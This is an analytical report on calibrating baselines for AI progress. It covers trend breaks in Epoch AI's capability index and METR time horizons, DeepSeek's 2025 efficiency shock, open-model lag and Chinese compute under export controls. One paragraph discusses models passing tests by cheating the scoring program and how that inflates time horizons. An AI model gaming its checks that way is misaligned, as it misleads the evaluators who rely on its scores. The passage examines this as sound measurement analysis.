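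Epoch AI's figures imply an F-statistic of about 10 for the extra slope. If April 2024 had been chosen in advance, the threshold at the usual 5% level would have been 4.6. Searching thousands of dates makes a large F-statistic more likely by chance, and the tables economists commonly use for such searches put the threshold at about 9. The break still passes narrowly, but those tables assume far more than the 17 observations here.

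Only six of the 17 records come before April 2024, and four of those are models from before 2023, whose scores are very uncertain. The 90% range for one of them, Megatron-Turing NLG, runs from 94 to 127. Epoch AI advises caution with these early scores but reports that leaving them out does not change its conclusions much. Without them, however, the trend line before April 2024 rests on two models, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Analysts using the Bai and Perron method often require each segment to hold at least 15% of the data, which here would be three points, and a line fitted to so few can easily follow noise.

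### Testing the trends on later data

Analysts can also compare trends by how well they forecast. In expanding-window cross-validation, they fit each candidate curve to the early data, measure its error on later data, add one more observation to the early data and repeat. This method needs no penalty for extra parameters, because a curve that fits noise will usually forecast badly.

The table is a small worked example based on the ECI scores that Epoch AI published in September 2026. It uses the records since GPT-4 and gives the typical error (root mean square) on records set in the next six months.

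| Data used for the fit | Records to forecast | Error of one line | Error with a separate line for reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five records to June 2024 | o1-mini, o1 | 10.5 points | Impossible, since no reasoning model existed |
| Seven records to December 2024 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o3-pro | 6.7 points | 4.8 points |

The single line was too low every time. The separate line for reasoning models was based on only two points and was too high every time, but it did better. The first row also shows the limit of the method, since no test on the June 2024 data could have favoured a trend that had not yet begun.

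Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) applies this test on a larger scale. It fits eight curves to each of four series: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and two indices that Epoch AI built, one from several mathematics benchmarks and the other from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks.

| Curve | Form | Growth it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | a + bt | Constant rate |
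| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and other models | One jump, then a new constant rate |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or a line with one bend if the BIC is lower | Constant rate that may change once |
| Log-augmented linear | a + t(b + c ln t) | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rate rises by a fixed amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Steady acceleration whose strength depends on p |
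| Exponential | a + b×e^(ct) | Rate rises by a fixed percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Infinite at date t₀ |

Before running the comparison, they chose the average error over the following six months as their main measure. The first fits used data up to January 2024 for the time horizon, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML V2. They also prepared the data in four ways, because a burst of releases can look like faster progress. One version included only record-setting models, one included the main numbered releases of three leading companies, and two used daily values of the best score so far. They then removed single observations or blocks of data to see whether the winning curve changed. A curve that beat the winner in at least 5% of these trials counted as about equally good.

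Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration on three of the four series, and this held in all four versions of the data. The curve that treats reasoning models separately from other models did best overall. In it, reasoning models start with a one-off jump and then improve two to three times as fast as the others. Several of the other accelerating curves did nearly as well on any single series, so Epoch AI concludes that it cannot determine a precise growth rate.

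That last finding is a problem for setting a baseline, because curves with similar errors over six months can differ enormously over five years. The reasoning split leads to steady growth, while the hyperbolic curve reaches an infinite score on a particular date. The test can justify rejecting the old straight line, but it can't determine which curve to extend over a long pledge period.

A single straight line fitted the WeirdML V2 results best, showing no acceleration. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, and developers have not concentrated their RL on such tasks. The data also cover only about a year before reasoning models, so the test might have missed a real break.

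Epoch AI warns that the three accelerating series consist mostly of programming and mathematics, which developers target and which suit reinforcement learning. Progress may not have sped up as much in fields where answers are harder to check. A government with a pledge about a field such as persuasion or legal work should therefore not assume that the pace of progress there has doubled.

### What caused the acceleration

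The first reasoning model, o1-preview, came out on 12 September 2024, five months after the estimated break and more than three weeks after the end of the break's 90% range. Reasoning models are the obvious explanation for the break, but these dates don't quite fit.

Part of the mismatch comes from the method. Segmented regression with joined lines cannot represent a jump, so if scores jump on one date, the fit has to start the steeper line earlier. Epoch AI later fitted separate lines to reasoning models and other models, which gave the rates of 6 and 14 points a year. On the day o1-preview came out, the line for reasoning models was at 137.3 and the line for other models was at 132.6, a jump of 4.7 points. Extended backwards, the two lines meet in early February 2024. If scores jumped in September and then rose faster, a fit with joined lines would therefore put the bend in the first half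 of the year. The 90% range doesn't account for this, because it was calculated with joined lines.

Extending the line for non-reasoning models to June 2026 would have given a baseline of about 144, but the record that month was 162.5. The jump accounts for about a quarter of that error and the faster slope for nearly all the rest.

Some evidence also suggests that the trend changed before o1-preview. Among non-reasoning models, the record was 126.2 in March 2023, 126.5 in February 2024 and 137.6 in February 2025, so the average gain of 6 points a year combines a flat year with a year of 11 points. Developers may already have been using more RL on checkable tasks, or better training data, before they released reasoning models. Alternatively, GPT-4 may have been so far ahead that competitors needed a year to catch up, which would make the flat year the exception. Each of these early scores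 has a range of about 7 to 9 points, so ten records are too few to show which explanation is right.

An apparent dating error in the data has little effect on the result. The table behind the April 2024 break lists Gemini 1.5 Pro at 132.3 with a release date in May 2024. In Epoch AI's later table, the May version scores 127.2 and the version released that September scores 132.7, so the earlier table seems to pair the September version's score with the May version's date. Replacing that record with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of 130 in June moves the best joined-line break by only about a month, to early May.

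Training compute is an unlikely cause, since it kept growing at about its old rate. Reasoning models remain the best explanation for the steeper slope since September 2024, but they probably don't explain all of the improvement earlier that year. Epoch AI uses "reasoning" as shorthand for three changes that came within a few months of each other: more inference compute, more RL, and models that write out their reasoning.

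The cause of a trend break affects how long the new trend should last. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once RL takes up a sizable share of developers' compute and can no longer grow so quickly. The ECI showed no such slowdown by June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 set a record half a point above the trend line for reasoning models.

### When the measure changes instead

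A series can also bend because its makers change the test. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) added tasks and changed or removed others that had confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or easy ways to cheat. It also moved to different evaluation software and re-estimated 14 of the 33 models in the earlier series. Most new values fell within the old confidence intervals, but those intervals are wide, and small changes in opposite directions for different models can together alter the trend.

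| Model | Original test suite | Revised suite, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 137 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Growth between them | 26-fold | 61-fold |
| Implied doubling time | 6.2 months | 4.9 months |

METR's January update measured time horizons on a new set of tasks. The older model's estimated horizon fell and the newer one's rose, so the trend between them became steeper even though neither model had changed. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* treats the update as confirmation that progress had sped up since 2024. The update added evidence for this, but some of the apparent speed-up came from the new tasks. An analyst who combines old estimates for some models with new estimates for others could create a trend break that appears in neither series.

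On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted each model's curve. Its software had added a penalty term instead of finding the values that best matched the results. Penalties of this kind usually flatten a curve, and for a model that passes most of the available tasks, a flatter curve reaches the 50% point at a longer task length. The correction lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 289 minutes on the original suite, 320 in January and 293 after the correction. These differences are small compared with its original confidence interval of 109 to 1,225 minutes, which covers about 14 months of progress at a doubling time of four months.

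METR considers time-horizon estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and it gave Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of "at least 16 hours" in 2026. If an analyst enters that as exactly 16 hours, and does the same for each stronger model that follows, the series will flatten and look like a slowdown. It is safer to leave these lower bounds out of a fitted trend or use a method that treats them as bounds.

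Testers also have to decide how to score cheating, where a model satisfies the scoring program without doing the task. Suppose a model completes half of all four-hour tasks honestly, β is 1, and it passes by cheating on a fifth of the attempts it would otherwise fail. If the tester counts those passes, the model's 50% time horizon rises from four hours to 6 hours 40 minutes. A constant rate of cheating raises every horizon by the same factor and doesn't change the trend's slope. But if newer models cheat more often, the measured trend depends on the scoring rule, so a pledge that uses time horizons has to specify the rule.

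ECI scores also change, because Epoch AI refits the index when new results arrive. GPT-5.2 scored 152.0 in the December 2025 data and 153.3 in the September 2026 data. A baseline written in ECI points should name the edition it uses, and later models should be scored on that edition.

### Whether capability has a unit at all

Lizka Vaintrob's more basic objection, in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* (2026), is that slopes and turning points in benchmark scores mean little unless the scores have natural units, which most lack. Gregory Lewis applies the point to both the ECI and the time horizon in *General capability* (2026). Nobody has shown that a ten-point gain on the ECI is the same amount of improvement anywhere on the scale, in the way that a ten-degree rise in Celsius is always the same amount of warming.

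According to Lewis, the spacing of ECI scores comes from the assumption that the same S-shaped curve describes every benchmark, apart from its position and slope. Without that assumption, the data show which models are better but not by how much. Time horizons have real units, but treating them as a measure of capability gives odd results. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 293 minutes and Opus 4.6's was 719, so by that measure the step between these neighbouring versions would be larger than all earlier progress. On a logarithmic scale, the same step is 1.3 doublings.

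Lewis also offers an alternative explanation of the 2024 break. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, mostly for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, and on average they separate strong models from weak ones about 1.5 times as sharply as older benchmarks do. If the tests shifted towards the strengths of reasoning models just as those models arrived, the index could have started rising faster even if general capability had not.

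Lewis sees something similar in METR's tasks. The easiest quarter or so are mostly single software actions, and most of the others are longer projects. The time-horizon trend steepens at about the point where models move from the single actions to the longer projects. If he is right, the agreement between the two series is weaker evidence than it looks, because both could have the same flaw. WeirdML V2, a single benchmark, shows no bend, which is consistent with both his account and Epoch AI's. Lewis admits that his evidence is far from conclusive.

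Baselines are still possible if Lewis is right. A pledge can use an arbitrary unit if the parties agree on it and it stays the same throughout the pledge period, just as a price index is useful without measuring well-being. But his argument does weaken the inference from a bend in the index to faster AI progress. An analyst can test for Lewis's effect by fitting the trend to a fixed set of older benchmarks that the models have not yet outgrown, and checking whether the break is still there. His objection does not apply to statements about order, such as which model is better or when a developer first matched a rival's score, because they do not depend on the spacing of the scale.

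### How long the break took to detect

Epoch AI reported the April 2024 break around the end of December 2025, about 20 months later. Some of that delay was unavoidable. The table shows what Epoch's test would have found on the same scores if someone had run it after each of several record-setting models.

| Latest record included | Number of records | BIC advantage of two lines over one |
|---|---|---|
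| o1, December 2024 | 11 | −0.3 |
| o3, April 2025 | 13 | 0.2 |
| o3-pro, June 2025 | 14 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 15 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 17 | 3.4 |

Two lines first fit better than one in April 2025, a year after the break, and only by a negligible amount. Statisticians commonly treat a difference below 2 as hardly worth mentioning, and the advantage doesn't exceed 2 until August 2025, 16 months after the break. Even an agency that reran the test after every release could have saved only about four months. In practice it would have saved less, because some of the benchmark results behind these scores came out after the models did.

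The time-horizon series took about as long. Epoch AI dates its break to October 2024, with a speed-up of 40%. METR's original report in March 2025 mentioned a possible acceleration, but based on only six data points. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a METR staff member recalls that in early 2026 it was still unclear whether the faster trend was real. The older trend implied a horizon of just under 20 hours by the end of the year, and the staff member raised their median guess only to 24 hours. METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview from an evaluation in March 2026.

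If the index grows by 15.5 points a year while the baseline assumes 8.3, the baseline falls 12 points behind during a 20-month delay, which is about 17 months of growth at the old rate.

The effect on a pledge depends on how often reviewers meet. Suppose a state had set a baseline in April 2024 using the old rate, then held its growth a quarter below the true path. By an annual review in April 2025, its index would have risen 11.6 points, 39% more than the baseline allowed. Reviewers would have recorded a failure when the test for a break was still close to a coin toss. By the second annual review, Epoch AI's finding would have been available for four months.

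Parties to the Paris Agreement report on their progress every two years and submit new pledges every five. On a two-year cycle, the finding would have come just before the first report. On a five-year cycle, it would have come a third of the way through, but a baseline left uncorrected until the end would have been about 36 points too low.

Reviewers could shorten the delay by accepting weaker evidence, but this would cause more false alarms. In December 2024, the best-fitting trend break in the ECI records was a slowdown dated to March 2022. An analyst acting on it would have lowered the baseline's growth rate eight months after progress sped up.

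## Judging an efficiency shock: DeepSeek in 2025

The tests for a trend break need a year or more of later data, but analysts sometimes have to judge a surprising release within days. In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek surprised observers with how little it seemed to have spent on models that rivalled the best American ones. Many concluded that powerful AI no longer needed much compute, and anyone who kept a baseline for compute had to decide whether to lower it.

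Efficiency might have broken from its trend, or costs might have been falling quickly for years while few people outside the industry watched. An analyst can tell which by estimating what a model of that quality would have cost on the old trend and comparing that with what the developer spent.

### What DeepSeek released and what it spent

DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose model, in late December 2024. R1, a reasoning model built on V3, followed on 20 January 2025. Anyone could download the weights of both. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports that V3 scored about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a range of benchmarks. R1 came close to OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek quoted results for R1 and o1 on 11 benchmarks, and o1 did better on six, according to Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* (2025).

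DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips and calculated the cost by multiplying the chip hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1 used 512 chips for 198 hours and then for about 80 more, plus 5,000 chip hours to make training data. The last row of the table prices those hours at the same $2.

| Stage | Chip hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| V3 pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.33 million |
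| Training V3 to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $0.24 million |
| V3 post-training | 5,000 | $0.01 million |
| **V3 in total** | **2,788,000** | **$5.58 million** |
| Turning V3 into R1 | about 147,000 | about $0.29 million |

The widely quoted $5.6 million is the estimated cost of renting the hardware for V3's final training run. DeepSeek says the figure excludes earlier research and trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries. Bank of America called the claim "misleading" because it omitted research costs, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*.

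DeepSeek probably spent much more outside V3's final training run than the $5.6 million quoted for the run itself. An unconfirmed report put its stock at 50,000 chips of the H800's generation, worth about $1 billion. Renting that many at $2 an hour would cost about $880 million a year, and V3's final run would have used 0.6% of the year's chip hours. OpenAI spent $5 billion on research computing in 2024, roughly six times that rental estimate. The $5 billion is about 900 times DeepSeek's $5.6 million, but that ratio compares one company's whole research effort with another's final training run.

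The figure for the final run is plausible. Training takes roughly six operations per token for each parameter in use, so Epoch AI multiplies 6 by 37 billion parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens to get about 3×10²⁴ FLOP. The chips could finish this in 55 days at only 23% of their theoretical speed. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses a general cost formula to estimate 2.9×10²⁴ FLOP and 2.5 million chip hours, close to the 2.8 million hours DeepSeek reported. Outsiders can check the model's size from its weights, but they have to rely on DeepSeek for the number of tokens.

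### Where the savings came from

A design called mixture of experts saved the most arithmetic. Most of a language model's parameters are in layers that process each token separately. DeepSeek split these layers into 256 small networks, called "experts", plus one that every token uses. For each token, a router scores the 256 experts and activates the eight with the highest scores. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion of them, or 5.5%, on any one token, which reduces training compute accordingly.

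The design spreads the experts across different chips, so the chips have to exchange data at almost every layer. Epoch AI estimates that, without countermeasures, this traffic alone could have taken longer than the 55 days of training. DeepSeek scheduled the traffic to overlap with the arithmetic and limited how many machines each token could visit. It also had to keep the router from sending every token to the same few experts, so after each training step it lowered the scores of overloaded experts and raised those of underused ones.

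V3 also saves memory. To write each token, a model uses stored information about every earlier token, called the key-value cache, which grows with the length of the text. V3 stores a compressed version and rebuilds what it needs from that, which takes some extra arithmetic. This cuts the cache by up to 93.3%, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025). The saving mostly makes a finished model cheaper to run, but it also mattered for R1 because RL requires the model to write huge numbers of long answers.

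DeepSeek also did most of V3's arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles the speed. Eight-bit numbers cover a narrow range, so a few extreme values can spoil a calculation. To prevent this, DeepSeek scaled the numbers in small groups, added up the results at higher precision and kept the most sensitive parts of the model in the older formats. In trials on smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit version's.

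For R1, DeepSeek added the kind of RL used in other reasoning models, with a way of scoring answers that takes little compute. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and DeepSeek scored each answer by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If four of the 16 are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes answers with positive scores more likely. A first version, R1-Zero, learned this way without any human-written solutions, and its score on the AIME mathematics exam rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek used further rounds of training on examples and RL to produce R1.

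Most of these methods predated January 2025. DeepSeek's V2 paper described the compressed cache in mid-2024, and Epoch AI concludes that DeepSeek developed most of the ingredients of R1's success gradually during that year. An analyst who had read the V2 paper would have been much less surprised.

### The market reaction and the rival readings

On Monday 27 January 2025, Nvidia's shares fell by about 17%, cutting its market value by some $600 billion. American AI infrastructure stocks lost nearly $1 trillion in total, according to *DeepSeek made it even harder for US AI companies to ever...* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The sell-off came a week after DeepSeek released R1 and a month after it released V3, even though the $5.6 million figure was for V3.

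Investors were acting on the idea that a small company had matched billion-dollar models for a few million dollars. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) put V3's cost at one-fiftieth that of comparable models. *Beyond the AI hype*, a briefing by the Centre for Future Generations, gave policymakers a milder version, taking DeepSeek as a sign that lower upfront costs would let more companies compete.

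Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gave the opposite reading two days after the crash in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He describes a steady flow of ideas that each make training cheaper, many by a factor of about 1.2, some by 2 and a few by 10. Developers spend the savings on better models, so their budgets keep rising. In his view, V3 was "an expected point on an ongoing cost reduction curve", and the new thing was that a Chinese company had reached it first. He had an interest in saying so, since DeepSeek competes with Anthropic and he was arguing for stricter chip export controls. He thought the existing controls were not the main reason DeepSeek had economised.

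He also explained that R1 was cheap because developers had only just begun to scale up RL. At that stage, spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million still brought large gains, so several companies with a good base model could produce a reasoning model. The blogger thezvi agrees in *DeepSeek-r1-0528 Did Not Have a Moment* and adds that R1 arrived just before a series of American releases, when the gap looked smallest. DeepSeek's own figures support this account, since turning V3 into R1 took about 5% as many chip hours as training V3.

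### How fast efficiency normally improves

To decide between the readings, an analyst needs to know the normal rate of improvement. Published estimates of that rate vary by a factor of more than ten, partly because they measure different things.

| Estimate | What it measures | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, 2012–2019 | Compute needed to match one image-recognition model | 1.7-fold |
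| Centre for Future Generations | Algorithmic efficiency | about 3-fold |
| Amodei | Training cost at fixed capability, including better hardware | about 4-fold |
| Epoch AI | Cost of reaching a fixed capability | very roughly 5- to 10-fold |
| GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Price per token, tenfold lower after 15 months | 6.3-fold |
| An OpenAI manager, quoted by CFG | Price per token, 99% lower after 18 months | 22-fold |

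Price-based estimates are a poor guide to training costs, because prices also fall when competition squeezes profit margins or when a small model takes over the work of a large one. CFG is also unsure how accurate the 99% figure is. Three- to tenfold a year is a reasonable range for checking training costs. Amodei's fourfold estimate is within that range, though he calls it a guess.

### Calculating the expected cost

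The expected cost of a new model is

E = C / (g^(m/12) × q).

Here C is the cost of a comparable older model, g is the normal yearly gain, m is the number of months between the two training runs, and q corrects for quality. If the new model is weak enough that the older recipe could have matched it at half the cost, q is 2.

Amodei says that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" to train and that V3 came close to American models 7 to 10 months older. The table uses $30 million and nine months. The middle column treats V3 as Sonnet's equal. The right-hand column uses a q of 2, which Amodei considers generous to DeepSeek. The percentages compare V3's $5.58 million with the expected cost.

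| Normal yearly gain | Expected cost, equal quality | Expected cost, q = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.68-fold | $20.3 million (V3 cost 27% of this) | $10.2 million (55%) |
| 3-fold | $13.2 million (42%) | $6.6 million (85%) |
| 4-fold | $10.6 million (53%) | $5.3 million (105%) |
| 10-fold | $5.3 million (105%) | $2.7 million (209%) |

If efficiency improves threefold a year and the two models were equal in quality, V3 cost less than half of what the trend predicted, which looks like a break. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, V3's cost was on trend. If V3 was the weaker model, it cost slightly less than predicted at the threefold rate and twice the prediction at the tenfold rate. The verdict therefore depends on the yearly efficiency gain and the difference in quality, and nobody outside the companies knew either number well.

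Amodei's figures support his conclusion that V3 was on trend, but not his suggestion that it fell short. He allows for a 3- to 4-fold drop in cost over time, doubles it for quality, and concludes that a cost eight times lower would be normal and that V3 was "on-trend at best". But a fourfold yearly gain over 7 to 10 months gives only a 2.2- to 3.2-fold drop, or 4.5- to 6.3-fold after the correction for quality. If Sonnet cost $30 million, V3 was 5.4 times cheaper, which is in the middle of that range.

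The formula can also run backwards, to give the yearly gain that would make V3 normal:

g = (C / (q × V3's cost))^(12/m).

With the same inputs, the implied efficiency gain is 9.4-fold a year at equal quality and 3.7-fold with q at 2. If Sonnet cost anywhere from $20 million to $50 million, the gain ranges from 2.2-fold to almost 19-fold a year across both quality assumptions. The calculation is too coarse to exclude a modest break, but it rules out the extreme claims. A 50-fold saving over nine months would mean a 184-fold gain per year, far beyond any estimate in the previous table. Measured from GPT-4's release, 21 months before V3, the same saving requires a gain of only 9.4-fold a year. Much of the shock came from comparing V3 with models that were already old.

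Because dollar costs are secret, an analyst can compare training compute instead. Epoch AI lists GPT-4 at 2.1×10²⁵ FLOP, 6.4 times as much as V3. Over the 21 months between the two models, that is an efficiency gain of 2.9-fold a year. The true gain was higher because V3 was the better model, but this is no reason to abandon the usual range.

Comparing two models released close together gives meaningless rates of efficiency progress. In May 2025 an updated R1 scored 142.2 on the ECI with about 4×10²⁴ FLOP of training compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had scored 142.0 three months earlier with about eight times as much. As a trend, that would be an efficiency gain of several thousandfold a year. Developers differ in efficiency at any given time, and treating that difference as progress made over a few months greatly exaggerates the annual rate. A comparison over a year or two, with more than one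 older model, is much safer.

### What happened after the shock

A lasting break should show up in later data. If DeepSeek had found savings that its American rivals lacked, open-weight models should have caught up, but they fell slightly further behind. If everyone had adopted the savings and efficiency had jumped across the industry, the ECI should have started rising faster again in 2025, since training compute kept growing at its old rate. Instead, the June 2026 record was within half a point of the trend line that began in September 2024.

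DeepSeek kept improving but did not pull ahead. Its V3.2 model of December 2025 scored 146.5 on the ECI with 4.2×10²⁴ FLOP, about four points more than the May version of R1 on nearly the same compute. This efficiency gain works out to roughly 8 points a year, compared with 14 for the frontier, and the margins of error on the two models' scores are as large as the difference between them.

In 2026 DeepSeek released preview versions of two V4 models. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion per token, while V4-Flash has 284 billion and uses 13 billion. The main advance is that they process long texts more efficiently. V4 merges neighbouring entries in the key-value cache and, in some layers, looks up only the most relevant ones. With a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27% of the compute per token and 10% of the cache that V3.2 needed, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

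DeepSeek used part of its efficiency gains for a larger training run. It trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, which comes to 9.7×10²⁴ FLOP by Epoch AI's formula (six operations per active parameter per token), about three times V3's compute. Post-training adds to this, putting V4-Pro almost exactly at the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. V3.2, which scored 20 points higher than GPT-4 on the ECI with a fifth of GPT-4's compute, is well below the threshold. If efficiency triples each year, a developer can reach a capability that once took 10²⁵ FLOP with about 10²⁴ two years later, so the models below a fixed threshold become more capable each year even if nobody tries to avoid it.

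### How far open models lag

The lag between open and closed models is a check on the idea that DeepSeek had changed the race.

| Measure | Date | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | October 2025 | 3 months, or 7 points |
| ECI, average since January | May 2026 | 4 months, or 8 points |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | June 2026 | 3.4 months for GLM-5.2 |
| Furniture assembly from photos | September 2026 | about 7 months |
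| Cyber capabilities | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI made the first ECI measurement and repeated it seven months later. The two cases with the longest lag are among the findings listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The June figure is from yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026). DeepSeek estimates V4-Pro's lag at 3 to 6 months, based on reasoning benchmarks. In January 2025, Epoch AI had estimated that DeepSeek was about six months behind American developers, and Amodei had estimated 7 to 10 months.

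The lags in months and the gaps in points in the ECI rows do not convert into each other. At 14 points a year, the frontier takes about seven months to gain 8 points, but the reported lag is four months. This can happen with a method like yaroslavvb's, which counts back to the date when a closed model first reached the open model's score. GLM-5.2 scored 51 and matched GPT-5.4, released 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model at GLM-5.2's release had scored 60. A lag in months can therefore look short just after an open release even when the open model is far behind the leader.

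All these lags may be too short. *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones. Part of the difference may come from outside companies hosting the open models badly during private tests. If the factor is right, the four-month lag on the ECI would be closer to eight months, which fits the two longer lags in the table.

Practical use lagged even further. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, while the open models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that earn Anthropic its revenue. "Nobody" is surely an exaggeration, but if they are broadly right, the relevant date for a baseline on the spread of capability is mid-2026, a year and a half after the crash in share prices.

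### Price per token and price per task

At its launch R1 cost $2.20 per million output tokens and o1 cost $60, 27 times as much. Epoch AI attributes most of the difference to OpenAI's profit margins, because DeepSeek was selling close to cost. An analyst who recorded the 27-fold price difference as an efficiency gain would therefore have greatly overstated the gain.

A user's cost for a task is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens it takes. DeepSeek charged $1.10 per million output tokens for V3 before discounts, and R1's price was twice that. In the training examples DeepSeek generated while developing R1, a mathematics answer averaged about 6,100 tokens. If R1 uses that many tokens on a question that V3 answers in 1,000, the answer costs 1.3 cents from R1 and 0.11 cents from V3, a 12-fold difference. The extra length does raise scores. When DeepSeek doubled the maximum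 answer length to 65,536 tokens late in R1-Zero's training, both the length of answers and the scores jumped.

The same trade-off appears in V4. V4-Flash performs comparably to V4-Pro on reasoning tasks when it has more tokens to think with. It uses about a quarter as many parameters per token, so the saving disappears if it has to write about four times as many tokens. Long tasks by AI agents use far more tokens. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. At R1's launch price, $1,000 buys about 450 million tokens.

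Tokens per task can also fall, as they did when GPT-5.2 on its low setting matched o4-mini's FrontierMath score. Because token use can rise or fall, a baseline for the cost of misuse or of automating a job should track the cost of a fixed task at a fixed success rate.

### Why cutting the compute baseline would have been wrong

More efficient models reduce total compute only if use grows more slowly than efficiency. If each unit of capability takes half as much compute and people want three times as many units, total compute rises by half. Demand after January 2025 followed this pattern. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that capital spending by the largest cloud companies had quadrupled since GPT-4's release, in line with Epoch AI's earlier projection, and that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. These figures show that efficiency did not reduce demand,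 though they do not prove that efficiency caused the increase.

Suppose an analyst in February 2025 was projecting that the computing power of newly sold AI chips would grow 2.5-fold a year, the rate since 2024, and cut the rate to 1.5-fold because of DeepSeek. If sales kept growing at the old rate, they had reached 5 times their starting level by November 2026, while the revised baseline had only doubled. A state that had pledged to stay a quarter below the revised baseline would by then have had to be 69% below its actual growth path.

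An analyst who believed the efficiency trend had broken should have raised the capability baseline and left the compute baseline alone until chip orders fell, because greater efficiency with steady growth in compute means faster progress in capability. Even that would have been premature on the evidence available by the end of January 2025. It would have been better to record a wider range for the yearly efficiency gain, from 3-fold to 10-fold, with a note to repeat the calculation when other developers published models of the same size.

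## Projecting Chinese computing power under changing export controls

American export controls limit which chips Chinese developers can buy, so their purchases do not depend on demand alone. The US government changed those controls at least nine times between October 2022 and November 2026, and twice dropped a measure within months of adopting it. A trend line fitted to Chinese computing power over those years therefore averages the effects of tighter and looser controls, and extending it assumes that future decisions will have the same average effect.

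### Four years of rules and reversals

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. According to the ChinaTalk newsletter's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, that rule limited a chip's arithmetic speed and the bandwidth of its links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which calculated about as fast as the A100 and H100 but had slower links. BIS closed this loophole in October 2023 with stricter limits on arithmetic. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has about 15% of the arithmetic power of the H200 sold elsewhere.

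The table groups ChinaTalk's estimates of legal purchases by the rule in force. One H100-equivalent (H100e) is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, measured in 8-bit operations per second.

| Period | Chips China could buy | H100e bought | H100e per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 to October 2022 | A100, AMD's MI250X | 63,000 | about 2,600 |
| October 2022 to October 2023 | A800, H800 | 155,000 | about 12,900 |
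| October 2023 to April 2025 | H20, AMD's MI308X | 245,000 | about 13,600 |

Legal supply rose fivefold after the first rule, partly because few companies anywhere wanted AI chips in 2020, and stayed flat after the second. Meanwhile, the computing power of newly sold chips worldwide was growing at least 2.5-fold a year, so China's legal share of it shrank. The H20 also has unusually fast memory, which the table's unit does not count. ChinaTalk considers the chip arguably better than the H100 for inference (answering users' questions), so Chinese inference capacity grew more than the last row suggests.

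In December 2024, BIS also restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory beside the processor in almost every leading AI chip. Chinese firms bought ahead of the rule, and Epoch AI estimates that they accumulated about 13 million stacks in the last months of 2024, enough for 1 to 2 million of Huawei's Ascend chips.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but BIS did not formally remove most of it until November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A baseline that included every rule on the books would have included this one for 22 months, even though it had no effect on supply.

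Washington reversed course more quickly on the H20. It required licences in April 2025, which stopped sales, and lifted the restriction in July. Beijing then restricted H20 imports, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), and sales did not resume.

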